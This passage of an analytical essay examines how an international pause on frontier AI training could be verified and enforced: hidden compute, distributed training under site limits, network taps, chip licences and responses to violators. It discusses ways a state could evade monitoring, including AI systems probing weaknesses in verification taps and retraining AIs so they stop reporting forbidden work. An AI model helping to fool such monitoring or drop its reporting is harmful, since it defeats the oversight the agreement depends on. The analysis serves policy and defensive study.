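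*How to Catch a GPU* reaches a similar conclusion. It acknowledges that its estimates can't fully rule out a hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e, although the larger site would be difficult to conceal. On Scher and Thiergart's figures, the smaller site would draw about 12 megawatts and the larger about 120.

Better detection also requires countries to disclose more. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this the transparency-security trade-off, because even basic facts such as where a country's chips are and how many it has may reveal strategically sensitive information. Governments might accept a count of their chips much more readily than a search of their bases.

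### Six layers

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the American research organisation RAND, divide verification into checking that declared computing follows the rules and checking that there is no undeclared computing. Undeclared computing can be secret work on chips that inspectors know about, or work on chips that they don't know about. A violator needs only one gap, so the system is roughly as good as its weakest part.

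They propose six layers of verification:

1. Security features inside AI chips record what the chips do, and could stop a chip from working if its owner breaks the rules.
2. Network taps copy a sample of the data passing between chips, and inspectors compare it with the work the owner declared.
3. Analogue sensors measure things like power use, which shows whether the chips are doing more work than the owner admits.
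4. Whistleblower programmes let employees report violations.
5. Interviews with employees may expose a violation that nobody meant to reveal.
6. National intelligence agencies look for violations themselves, with or without the other country's help.

Taps and sensors only work where somebody has installed them. To deal with hidden sites, Baker and colleagues would also track chips from factory to scrap and use sealed servers that stop working if the owner breaks the rules. The first three layers still need a lot of engineering. The other three could start quickly, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to hide something. RAND published the proposal as a working paper, before peer review.

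The authors describe the layers as largely independent. If each had a 30% chance of finding a particular project, six independent layers would together have an 88% chance. If any project that escaped one layer also escaped the others, the combined chance would still be 30%.

The layers look less independent than that when a site is hidden. The first three mostly depend on registered or modified chips, so old chips stockpiled before the agreement could escape all three. The others depend heavily on people. A ruler who frightens staff or selects them carefully would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and the recruitment of spies all at once, though intercepted messages might still reveal the project.

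### Training spread over many small sites

A violator might try to keep each site under the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100e by spreading chips over many sites and connecting them through the internet. The draft forbids such networks, but the ban wouldn't help much if nobody could detect them.

Chips in a normal data centre exchange data almost constantly, over links thousands of times faster than a home connection. A newer family of methods called DiLoCo needs far less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then sends out a compressed summary of how the weights have changed. The sites average these changes, update their copies and start again. Because the copies drift apart between exchanges, the resulting model is worse than one trained in a single data centre with the same number of operations.

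Robi Rahman of MIRI built a simulator to find out how much worse training across many small sites is than training in a single data centre. Rahman assumed sites of at most 16 H100e, ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits a second and a maximum training time of about two years. The simulator searches for the cheapest arrangement that reaches a given amount of training compute. It also estimates how large a well-designed run in a single data centre would have to be to produce an equally good model.

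| Training compute | Sites | Hardware cost | Equally good run in one data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI limit | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Breaking the MIRI limit this way would be cheap, but reaching the frontier would be expensive. The last run in the table costs almost nine times as much as the one before it, but the model is only as good as one from a central run less than twice as large. Small sites can't hold a very large model, so the violator has to keep training a smaller one long after further training has stopped improving it much.

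Rahman concludes that distributed training could produce models as capable as today's best. His figures make this doubtful, because the best model in the table is equivalent to a centralized training run with about a twentieth of Grok 3's compute. Better methods could still make that much compute enough to train a dangerous model.

The results for a few sites are also more reliable than those for thousands. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the MIRI limit. The simulator's main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and Rahman extends them to up to 250 times that number. He also assumes the violator has enough good training data for the largest runs, which may be too generous.

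MIRI has since changed its draft in response. The original limit counted only computing speed, so a site using slower chips with a lot of memory could stay below the limit and still hold a large model. The new definition also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Rahman estimates that under this definition a violator would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost roughly 50% more.

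MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), an earlier summary of the same research, put the cost increase at nearly double. It concluded that a violator was highly unlikely to keep such a network secret. The parties would have collected most chips at the start, so few would be left to hide. Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and any technician could report what they saw. An inspector who found one site might find evidence leading to the rest.

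This argument is strongest for an enormous network. In the later paper, reaching ten times the MIRI limit takes only 34 sites, or perhaps 170 with the memory rule, and a security service could probably find enough trustworthy technicians for 170 sites. The later paper is also more cautious about detecting governments' projects. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against companies and other private groups but low against states. He expects chip registers and challenge inspections to be moderately effective against states, and thinks monitoring internet traffic would achieve very little against anyone.

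Other researchers are more worried. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could become much harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. It compares the practice to splitting up bank deposits so that each one stays below the amount a bank has to report. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart were already worried that a state might divide 100,000 chips among twenty sites. They thought a government that wanted to cheat would pay for this even if it made training 30% more expensive.

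Distributed training weakens some detection methods more than others, so the two sides disagree less than it seems. It makes buildings harder to find, but the violator still has to get the chips, and needs more of them because distributed training is less efficient. More sites also mean more people who know something about the project. Baker and colleagues therefore expect chip tracking and whistleblowing to keep working when chips are spread over fairly small clusters, while satellite images and site searches become less useful. If violators could train dangerous models on thousands of ordinary consumer devices, chip tracking would fail too, and inspectors would depend mostly on what people tell them.

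### What does silence prove?

Suppose other governments initially see a 20% chance that a country has a covert project. If it does, each year's search has a 30% chance of finding it. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Three years of searches find nothing.

Imagine 1,000 countries in this position, 200 of them with a covert project. After three years, searchers would have found about 131 of the projects and missed 69. The other 800 countries have nothing to find. So among the 869 countries where searchers found nothing, 69 have a project, which is about 8%. In general, after n years the chance is:

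0.2 × 0.7ⁿ / (0.2 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.8)

After ten years without a finding, it would be below 1%. But the formula gives each year's search the same chance of success, even though projects that escape the first search are more likely to be the ones that the searchers can't see.

Suppose instead that half of the possible projects are careless and the other half are very well hidden. Each year's search has a 60% chance of finding a careless project and no chance of finding a well-hidden one. The average chance of finding a project in the first year is still 30%. After three years, about 6 of the 100 careless projects and all 100 of the well-hidden ones remain undetected. The chance that a quiet country has a project is then about 12%.

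| Years without a finding | If each year is a fresh chance | If half of projects are undetectable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 8% | 12% |
| 5 | 4% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 11% |

In the second case, repeating the same search for thirty years instead of three would hardly lower the chance, which never falls much below 11%. A different kind of search might lower it further if it can find the projects that the first one misses. A government would therefore learn more from adding chip records to its satellite images than from buying another satellite.

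Nuclear inspectors aim for a much higher chance of detection than 30%. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) bases its model of secret programmes on the IAEA's target of about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. If a search for hidden chips were that good, one year of finding nothing would lower the 20% probability to about 2.4%. But hidden chips would probably be harder to detect, because inspectors checking declared uranium know where to look.

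With a 30% chance of detection each year, a four-year project would have a 76% chance of being discovered before it finished, which is above the two-thirds chance that was enough to deter an ambitious ruler in the earlier example. A two-year project would have only a 51% chance of discovery, so it might still tempt such a ruler. A ruler who was sure their project was one of the undetectable ones wouldn't be deterred at all.

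### Is a dictatorship harder to watch?

Methods that depend on people talking could probably find a hidden AI project, because so many people would be involved. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in the paper on OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 in the one on Google's Gemini. Those counts leave out most of the people who build, guard and supply the data centres.

Suppose a project employs 300 people and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in any given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it that year is about 78%. If fear of the police cuts each person's chance to 0.05%, the chance of any report falls to about 14%. Cutting the staff from 300 to 30 instead would have the same effect. A dictator might manage both by choosing a few loyal people and using AI to do much of the work.

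In an open society, journalists and local residents can also write about a strange new building, and open-source researchers can collect what they publish. Rahman says purchases worth hundreds of millions of dollars are easy to detect when private firms make them in a market economy. A ruler who controls the banks, the suppliers and the press can hide such purchases more easily.

A dictatorship's secret projects can still be discovered. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. Democracies can also keep secrets, as the US did when it hid the Manhattan Project from its own public. Some evidence depends less on the political system, such as chips that have disappeared from a factory's records. Other countries might also notice, as Barnett suggests, if several leading researchers suddenly went to work somewhere secret.

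The difference still affects how much trust a clean record deserves. If the yearly chance of detecting a hidden project is 30% in an open country and 10% in a closed one, three years without a detection lower a 20% suspicion to 8% in the open country but only to 15% in the closed one. The closed country would have to accept more inspections to earn the same trust. Its ruler may consider that unfair, and would also lose some of the secrecy that keeps them in power. Relying mainly on chip records would reduce this problem, since both countries could open the same kinds of records.

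### Helping people to talk

The MIRI draft would offer rewards and legal protection to researchers who report secret projects. American financial regulators already pay informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. In one case that Wasil and colleagues describe, three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. A US bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would extend this model to people who report AI chip smuggling. The Senate had passed it by May 2026, according to Rahman, who would like a similar programme for illegal training runs.

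A reward is of little use to someone who can't contact the people offering it. In a police state, the government may monitor an employee's phone and computer, so a secure website isn't enough. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agreement require each country to send relevant employees on regular visits to a building that the inspectors control. Everyone would go for the same length of time, so guards outside couldn't tell who had reported something. Inspectors would ask narrow questions that both sides had approved, to protect trade secrets.

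A government could send actors in place of real staff, or leave out the people who know most. Inspectors could check the people it sent against published research and test whether they understood their supposed jobs. An actor might also report the deception for a reward. To discourage false accusations, inspectors would pay only after confirming the claim in some other way.

Baker and colleagues also suggest offering informants asylum or refugee status. That would probably matter more than money to an employee in a dictatorship, who might be killed for informing. But asylum only protects people who can get out of the country, and a ruler could prevent employees from leaving by keeping their families at home. Baker and colleagues doubt that any of these incentives would overcome a major state effort to select loyal staff and tell each of them very little.

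If AI systems take over most of the research, there will be fewer potential whistleblowers to protect. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring companies to train these systems to refuse forbidden work and report it. A violator could retrain the systems not to report it, but would need some people to do the retraining, and those people might reveal the project.

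## Could a state misuse or seize its declared data centres?

Inspectors may know where a data centre is and how many chips it holds without knowing what the chips are doing. The owner could train a forbidden model there and report the work as customer service. Or the ruler could expel the inspectors and openly use every chip in the country for forbidden training. Equipment that detects secret misuse does little against open seizure beyond raising the alarm.

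### Telling training from ordinary use

Inference means running a finished model without changing its weights, as when a chatbot answers a question. It uses the same chips as training and much the same arithmetic, so power readings can't reliably distinguish the two. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that power readings, the owner's declarations and recomputed samples are not enough without sensors on site. A reader of Plan A's verification scheme showed that an owner could easily shape the readings. Using only real training calculations, he had an AI system train a small network so that its power use, plotted over time, traced the outline of a reclining man.

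The flow of data is a clearer sign of training. In a large training run, the racks (cabinets of closely linked chips) constantly exchange updates to the model's weights. For a model with a trillion weights, one full update is about a terabyte, while a chatbot's answer is a few kilobytes. Plan A would physically remove the fast network that carries these updates between racks.

That wouldn't be enough, because the same reader roughly estimates that the ordinary network can carry about a quarter as much. He suggests also capping each rack at 10 megabytes a second, which is plenty for conversations but would make a full update take about a day. A cheat could then compress the updates and send them less often, as training methods for scattered sites do. With the settings of the Covenant-72B run, a rack would spend about 50 minutes sending data for every 5 minutes of computing, so training would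 be roughly ten times slower.

His target is a thousandfold slowdown. If 0.1% of the world's chips are hidden, a thousandfold slowdown would make all the declared chips about as useful for forbidden training as the hidden ones, and slowing them further would gain little. A tenfold slowdown falls far short, though nobody has trained a frontier-sized model this way and the real slowdown could be larger. Wiping each rack's memory regularly would also help, because racks that rarely communicate have to store their own changes until they next do.

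### One request, from question to verdict

Naci Cankaya, who works at MIRI, goes further in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. He proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a group of chips, then checking a random sample afterwards. The paper is a working draft, and he asks specialists to find its mistakes.

Suppose the US is checking a data centre in China. American sites would have the same equipment, with the roles reversed. Before using a model, the owner gives the US a hash of the model's weights and code, which is a short string of characters computed from those files. Any change to the files changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the files. This commits the owner to that exact model without revealing it to the US.

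A customer in Shanghai now asks the model to summarise a contract.

1. The question travels along an optical fibre into a sealed group of a few hundred chips. A splitter, which is little more than two glass fibres fused together, sends a copy of the light to a network tap.
2. The chips write the summary, which leaves over the same fibre. The tap computes hashes of all the traffic in both directions, without sorting it into questions, answers or files.
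3. The hashes go to both governments. China recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the American tap is sending nothing else. Chinese equipment also converts the outgoing signal from light to electricity and back, which removes any message hidden in the light. A second splitter lets the American side confirm that the hashes got through unaltered.
4. The owner stores the traffic and records which hashes belong to which request, which model answered it, and the settings needed to repeat the calculation.
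5. Weeks later, the US happens to pick those hashes. The owner must feed the original question and answer into a sealed room inside the data centre. It contains at least three computer systems, one trusted by China, one by the US and one by a third party.
6. Each system checks the data against the hashes and runs the registered model on the question again, which should produce exactly the same summary. It also checks that the request wasn't for a banned use.
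7. If all three agree, the room releases a very short verdict. The US learns that a random request was legal, but not that it concerned a contract.

If an owner were secretly training a model, the registered model couldn't reproduce some of the traffic. An owner who refuses to hand over the data, or hands over data that doesn't match the hashes, fails the check. If the three systems' results differ, no verdict is released and the governments have to investigate.

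The design needs three systems because nobody knows how to build a single system that both sides would trust. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control specialists spent three decades trying to make electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Cankaya therefore asks both sides to trust only simple parts they can inspect, such as the glass splitters. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops the tap on the same principle, but does not cover whether the declared work is legal or whether the owner has other sites.

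### How much cheating could get through?

As with the samples of registered chips, a small number of checks can provide strong evidence of compliance. Cankaya gives the example of 200,000 chips that answer 17 billion requests a day. If about 11,000 of those requests were checked each day, or one in 1.6 million, a day with no violations found would give 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules.

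That could still be almost five million forbidden requests a day. But if 0.01% of requests were forbidden every day, the chance of catching at least one would be about 67% on the first day and more than 99.9% within a week. A training run that took months would almost certainly be detected. Someone who misused a permitted model for one afternoon, perhaps to plan a cyberattack, would probably go undetected.

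These figures assume that the taps capture all traffic, but an owner might get data past them by radio or through the power cables. Cankaya thinks shielding and jamming could keep such leaks below a few kilobits a second, which is much easier than stopping them completely. At one kilobit a second, a trillion-weight model would take about 250 years to send, but a page describing a new training method would take about half a minute. China would have the same worry about the American system in the sealed room, which could steal a company's best ideas without copying its weights.

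The checks must also be able to identify forbidden work. No test can tell for every possible program whether it is training a model, and a cheat could disguise the code. Plan A would therefore allow only listed combinations of model and code. Another proposal would limit the data and compute each job may use. Repeating an answer takes only about 2 megabytes of input, even for a very long conversation, while repeating a training run on a trillion tokens (fragments of words) would take about a million times as much data and compute. One of the people who proposed this limit is excited about it, but others in the discussion hadn't yet worked out whether it would work.

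A more serious problem is that ordinary use of declared data centres can help with forbidden training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training then adjusts its weights to favour whatever worked. The attempts are inference and can take up much of the compute. A state could run them in its declared data centres and do only the adjusting on hidden chips, a possibility raised by one of the scheme's designers. The list of permitted models would keep the adjusted weights out of the declared sites, but the state could still use text generated there to train a different model elsewhere, which would let a small hidden project do far more than its own chips allow.

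False alarms could also ruin the system. A failed check might mean cheating, a software bug, or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If the US treated every mismatch as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, but if it got used to accepting innocent explanations, it could miss real cheating. A reader of Cankaya's draft expects AI inspectors to flag so many innocent requests that a cheating owner could persuade the other side to ignore the flags. Cankaya wants engineers to learn what normal faults look like before the system goes live, and both governments to agree in advance how to investigate failures.

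### What has anyone built?

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives the most optimistic cost estimate in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast episode from July 2026. He puts the first verification hardware at single-digit billions of dollars and expects it to add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion site. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander says the technology would take one to two years to get ready. Alexander has recommended grants to organisations developing it, so he knows the field but isn't neutral.

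*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, is a little more cautious, and says checks on data centres could be possible "within a few years" if governments make a serious effort. Cankaya's figures are targets rather than estimates. He wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, and to use existing parts so that installation takes weeks or months.

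Nobody has built the whole system or let a skilled team attack it. Its parts are at very different stages.

| Part | What people have built or tested | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial taps, including 60 devices that record traffic for the Frankfurt stock exchange | A version that can withstand attack by a hostile state |
| Filter for messages hidden in network traffic | A prototype from Rice University, built on a programmable switch | A version with fixed circuits that nobody can reprogram |
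| Exact recomputation | Cankaya's program, which reproduces a small model's calculations exactly | Speed |
| Memory wiping | A first test by the engineering firm Amodo Design | A faster and more complete wipe |
| AI inspectors | A demonstration that told training from inference using readings from the chips | Resistance to false readings and other tricks |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A proof for a model with 13 billion weights, in about 13 minutes on one chip | Lower cost, and a way to reproduce the chips' exact rounding |

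A zero-knowledge proof would make the sealed room unnecessary, because the owner could prove that the registered model produced an answer without revealing the weights or the customer's data. Cankaya answers the usual objection, that such proofs take too much computation, by pointing out that the owner would only need them for a tiny random sample of answers. In one small experiment, a proof took over a million times as long as the original calculation, but the 11,000 daily checks in his example would take about 100 of the 200,000 chips. A model a hundred times larger might need ten times as many chips for the same number of proofs.

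The price of the equipment also doesn't include the chips' lost computing time. The reader of Plan A's scheme understands Amodo's results to mean that wiping a rack took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. At that speed, a weekly wipe would use up a seventh of the data centre's capacity. One of the scheme's designers thinks that moving the storage drives out of the racks could cut the time to about 43 minutes. A daily wipe would then use up 3%. Making calculations exactly repeatable also slows some systems, by about 5% at the AI company Thinking Machines, according to a participant in the discussion. Even if Kokotajlo is right about the price of the hardware, the total cost could be several times his figure.

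Some chips can already certify their own work, using a protected area that signs a statement of which software ran there. For inference, *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that cloud companies have this technology in their infrastructure, but that the main AI providers don't offer it in their products. It estimates that the providers could adapt if a regulator gave them two or three years. Frontier training uses hundreds or thousands of chips, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in April 2026 that the versions on AI chips couldn't yet cover work shared among several. China would also have to trust Nvidia's signature, which seems unlikely during a dispute with Washington.

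Political acceptance may take longer than the engineering. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A assumes China would suddenly accept independent auditors and the US would suddenly be able to direct its companies as China does. Cankaya's design would require China to disclose less than opening its records would, because only hashes and short verdicts leave the data centre. But it still needs foreign sensors inside, a continuous record of who enters, and physical inspections, and neither government is likely to want those at a military site.

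### What if the ruler stops pretending?

In an open breakout, the ruler expels the inspectors and cuts the taps. The other side would notice almost at once, because the hashes would stop arriving. Its time to respond would then depend on how many chips the ruler holds.

A ruler with 50 million H100e, a quarter of the 200 million in the Plan A story at the start of 2029, could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 14 hours, because at 40% utilisation the chips perform about 2 × 10²² FLOP a second. A covert project with 500,000 H100e would need about 58 days for the same run.

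| Training run | 500,000 H100e | 50 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of Grok 3's | 23 days | 6 hours |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 58 days | 14 hours |
| 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the earlier guess for superintelligence | 32 years | 117 days |

A real project would take longer. The formula treats 50 million chips as one perfectly connected machine, but they would be spread over many sites with slower links between them. Training also happens in steps, each depending on the last, so beyond some point extra chips barely shorten a run. If the agreement had removed the fast networks between racks, the ruler's engineers would have to reinstall them before training.

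A project takes more than one training run, because some large runs fail, and the experiments beforehand take time. Kokotajlo expects there may be several changes of approach between today's AI and superintelligence, each with its own training runs and adjustments. A ruler who seized the chips could perhaps have a very large model within weeks, but nobody knows whether it would be superintelligent.

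The delay would be shorter if AI systems did the research. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that Plan A could make a breakout much faster by letting the world's compute grow while holding back progress in methods. In the scenario, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The 2040 figure deserves little confidence because it extrapolates one uncertain estimate across a ten-thousandfold increase in compute. But even two weeks would leave other governments very little time to respond.

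A violator under Plan A could also use every published method that the two governments had judged too dangerous to allow. The MIRI draft would limit research and training, so a violator would have less to seize.

Forethought expects a clever violator to begin in secret by disabling or fooling the monitoring. The state would then start the intelligence explosion and keep copying the results to safe places while preparing to defend its data centres. It might have millions of expert-level AIs searching for weaknesses in the taps, so Forethought suggests that AI systems everywhere have safeguards against such work. Checks made weeks later would be enough to catch a slow training run but would come too late here. The US would need to test samples every few hours and have immediate alarms.

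### Switches and licences

Kokotajlo wants the growth in compute to be reversible. If the deal broke down, the data centres built under it would stop working or be destroyed, and the world would return to roughly the balance of chips it had before the deal. One way to do this is to give each side control over the other's chips.

A kill switch lets the rival shut the chips down by sending a signal, but a ruler who controls the building can block that signal by unplugging a cable. With a licence, a chip stops unless it regularly receives a new permission, which the rival signs with a secret key that the owner doesn't have. Unplugging the cable would therefore make the chip stop. Under Plan A, American chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need them from the US.

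Shorter licences would limit how much computing a ruler could do with seized chips. A ruler who seized 50 million chips just after a monthly renewal could, in theory, complete about fifty runs of 10²⁷ FLOP before the licences expired. With daily renewal, there would be time for one run and most of another. But if a country's hospitals, banks and factories all depended on AI, a daily licence would mean that losing the connection for one day could shut them down.

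That dependence would also tempt governments to use the switches as leverage in other disputes. China could threaten to stop American chips during a quarrel over Taiwan or tariffs, and the US could do the same to China. Each might hold back because the other could retaliate, but a smaller country with no switch would lack that protection. Anyone who stole the signing keys could keep a violator's chips running, or blackmail a government that had broken no rule. The US and China might accept such a system if each were frightened enough of the other's AI, but probably not otherwise.

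Licences might work well against a company or a group of officers who took over one data centre, because they would have little time to defeat the lock. A state, however, could have bought the same chips years earlier and practised on them in secret. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to make hardware fully tamper-proof against such an opponent, and so assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will watch it constantly, but the guards would be gone if the state openly broke the agreement.

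The problem is worse if the owner also designs the chips. A Chinese lock inside an American chip works only if the American engineers left no way around it, and Cankaya cites a review that found no accepted way to prove that an electronic system lacks such a weakness. China could attach a lock to the outside, but the owner could remove it. So licences would be least reliable against the US, which has most of the chips. Chips made before the agreement might not have a lock.

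### Data centres in Mongolia and Canada

Plan A's other remedy is to keep new data centres out of the ruler's control by building them abroad. The US would put its own in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada, within America's. If one country broke the deal, the other could destroy the violator's data centres without attacking its territory, and ideally without killing anyone. The rule covers only new sites, but a hundredfold growth in compute would soon put about 99% of the chips in them.

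The big advantage over a switch is that a president who wanted to seize the chips would have to send an army to Mongolia, which borders only China and Russia. Forethought still thinks a violator might disrupt the other side's forces and fly in troops to protect the data centres, so it suggests banning the owner's armed forces from the host country and its surroundings. The violator could also copy its weights and methods home before the buildings were destroyed. It would then lack chips, but would have a head start once it built or bought more.

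Mongolia and Canada would also have to agree. They might receive taxes, investment and cheap access to AI, but they would be hosting targets. A host government could demand more money each year or seize the sites itself. American companies would object to building in a country where a foreign army could, by design, destroy their property. A rival planning a war over something else could also destroy the data centres first and invent a violation afterwards.

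The arrangement becomes harder with three powers. Forethought imagines that Europe catches up and puts some of its data centres near the US and some near China. Neither the US nor China could then destroy all of Europe's data centres alone. The US would have to rely on China to destroy those near China, and China and Europe could break the agreement together.

### Would the other side use them?

A threat to disable or destroy chips works only if the violator believes the other side will carry it out. Forethought's biggest doubt about Plan A is whether such a threat would be credible. The fear of retaliation that underlies nuclear deterrence could protect the violator here. If the US broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centres, the US could destroy China's in return. If China did nothing, both countries would keep their chips and race.

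The exchange would also leave China weaker relative to the US. In Plan A's figures for 2040, China has a little more than half as much compute as the US. Each country would keep some chips in storage where the other couldn't reach them, in proportion to what it held before the deal. After mutual destruction, China would have only a tenth as much compute as the US, and the US might already have copied its new AI to safety, so a Chinese leader might well prefer to race.

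The economic damage would also give a leader reason to hesitate. Destroying only the data centres would leave factories that could quickly replace them. Plan A therefore also puts chip factories and robots where the rival can destroy them, and by the late 2030s these could make up most of the physical economy. Forethought notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips, which cost it far less than this destruction would. A leader who took a few days to decide might be too late.

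Somebody must also decide what counts as a violation serious enough to justify this. One critic of the AI Futures Project's plan objects that the plan describes the monitoring and the mutual threat in detail but has almost no procedures for making decisions. Forethought suggests that as the stock of chips grows, governments could give the decision to highly reliable AI systems, which would bomb the data centres without human approval if they detected a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but it would also make a false alarm disastrous. If such a system had a 1% chance each year of mistaking a fault for a breakout, there would be almost a 10% chance over a decade that it destroyed the data centres of a country that had complied.

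## What could other states do about a violator?

Other states' options depend largely on how much time they have. In the earlier example, a covert project with half a million hidden chips needed about four years. A ruler who openly seized 50 million declared chips might need only about four months. Economic pressure that takes two years to hurt could stop the covert project but would come too late to stop the open one.

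### Seven responses, from mild to severe

The timings in this table are rough judgements, based partly on the nuclear cases.

| Response | Time to take effect | Against a four-year covert project | Against a four-month breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning | Days | Early enough, if the ruler is willing to stop | Early enough, but the ruler already expects it |
| Public exposure | Days to publish, perhaps years to convince others | Often early enough | Adds little, because the breach is already public |
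| Loss of shared benefits | Weeks | Early enough, but mild | Early enough, but mild |
| Sanctions | Years | Probably too late | Too late |
| Cut-off of chips and parts | At once for new chips, years for installed ones | Delays the project | Almost no effect |
| Sabotage | Days, after months or years of preparation | Early enough, if someone finds the site | Works only if the preparations are complete |
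| Military attack | Hours or days after the order | Early enough, if someone finds the site | Early enough, if leaders decide quickly |

A private warning is easy to give and lets a ruler stop without public humiliation. It also suits cases where the accuser isn't sure, because the other government may have an innocent explanation or may not know what one of its own agencies is doing. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a member that raises a concern must notify the suspect, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. They modeled this on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, but they think even five may be too long. But a warning gives a cheat time to empty the building, as Iraq tried to do.

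Other states can expose a violator quickly, but exposure is slow to work. The accuser has to show evidence, which may give away a spy, and other governments may not accept the evidence. The IAEA took almost four years to conclude that a building Israel had bombed in Syria was probably a nuclear reactor.

Members could also cut a violator off from the agreement's AI services and other benefits, but a ruler who expects to own a superintelligence won't much mind losing access to weaker AI.

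Sanctions would hurt more, but they have been slow to work. After the Security Council first ordered Iran to stop enrichment, it took nine years for Iran to accept firm limits, which is more than twice as long as the covert project needs.

Cutting off a project's chip supply stops it from growing but leaves it the chips it already has. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety count this among several ways to disrupt a rival. They think the supply chain for the best AI hardware is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. A cut-off would badly hurt a project that still had to buy most of its chips.

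Other states could sabotage the violator's AI project by corrupting its training software, damaging its cooling system or cutting its power. The US and Israel reportedly used Stuxnet, a computer program, to destroy many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010. The victim may not know who was responsible for the sabotage, or may be able to pretend not to know, which makes retaliation less likely. But saboteurs first need a way into the target's systems, and a state that starts looking for one only once the agreement is broken will probably be too late.

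A military attack is the fastest response once a leader orders it, though the leader may take weeks to decide. It may not end the project. In the earlier example, a project that loses 90% of its chips before its main training run, and can't replace them, falls behind by log(10)/log(g) years if methods improve by a factor of g each year. The delay is about 2.1 years if methods improve threefold a year, and about 5.7 years if they improve 1.5-fold. The attackers would have to get inspectors in during that time or attack again.

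### Who may attack under the MIRI draft?

If the suspect's explanation isn't good enough, the accuser could ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. The suspect would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's call, and in the meantime officials from another member could search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year and could reject individual inspectors.

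If the Council finds a violation, it can impose more monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include hacking, seizing chips and bombing a data centre.

But Article XII lets any member act alone, without waiting for the Executive Council, on "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is working towards superintelligence or is about to start. The target can be a country that never joined. Force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the member must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The Executive Council reviews any attack afterwards.

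The evidence doesn't have to show that anyone is close to superintelligence, because any unauthorised training run above the limit counts, including a secret run the size of DeepSeek-V3's. This gives members a much clearer test than "dangerous AI", but only the requirement that a response be "proportionate" would rule out an air strike over a run that reproduced an old Chinese model.

The attacker must publicly state what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ended, or once the violator verifiably surrenders or destroys the chips. It can't annex territory or use the attack to change the violator's government. In return, the other members promise not to retaliate or treat a measured attack as aggression.

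The later review would mean little if the attacker were the United States or China, because either country could veto a finding against itself. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same article on attacks, which also lets a single government attack first and justify itself later. Its Council, however, has fifteen seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and makes most decisions by majority, so no country alone could block an inspection or a finding. That seems fairer, but the United States and China have the most chips and might refuse to join a body that could outvote them.

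A state can't escape these provisions by leaving. Before it leaves, it must give up or disable its large clusters and chip-making machines, and members may still attack it afterwards if it works on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea in 2006, after it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but admit that they failed to stop its weapons programme.

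### The argument for air strikes

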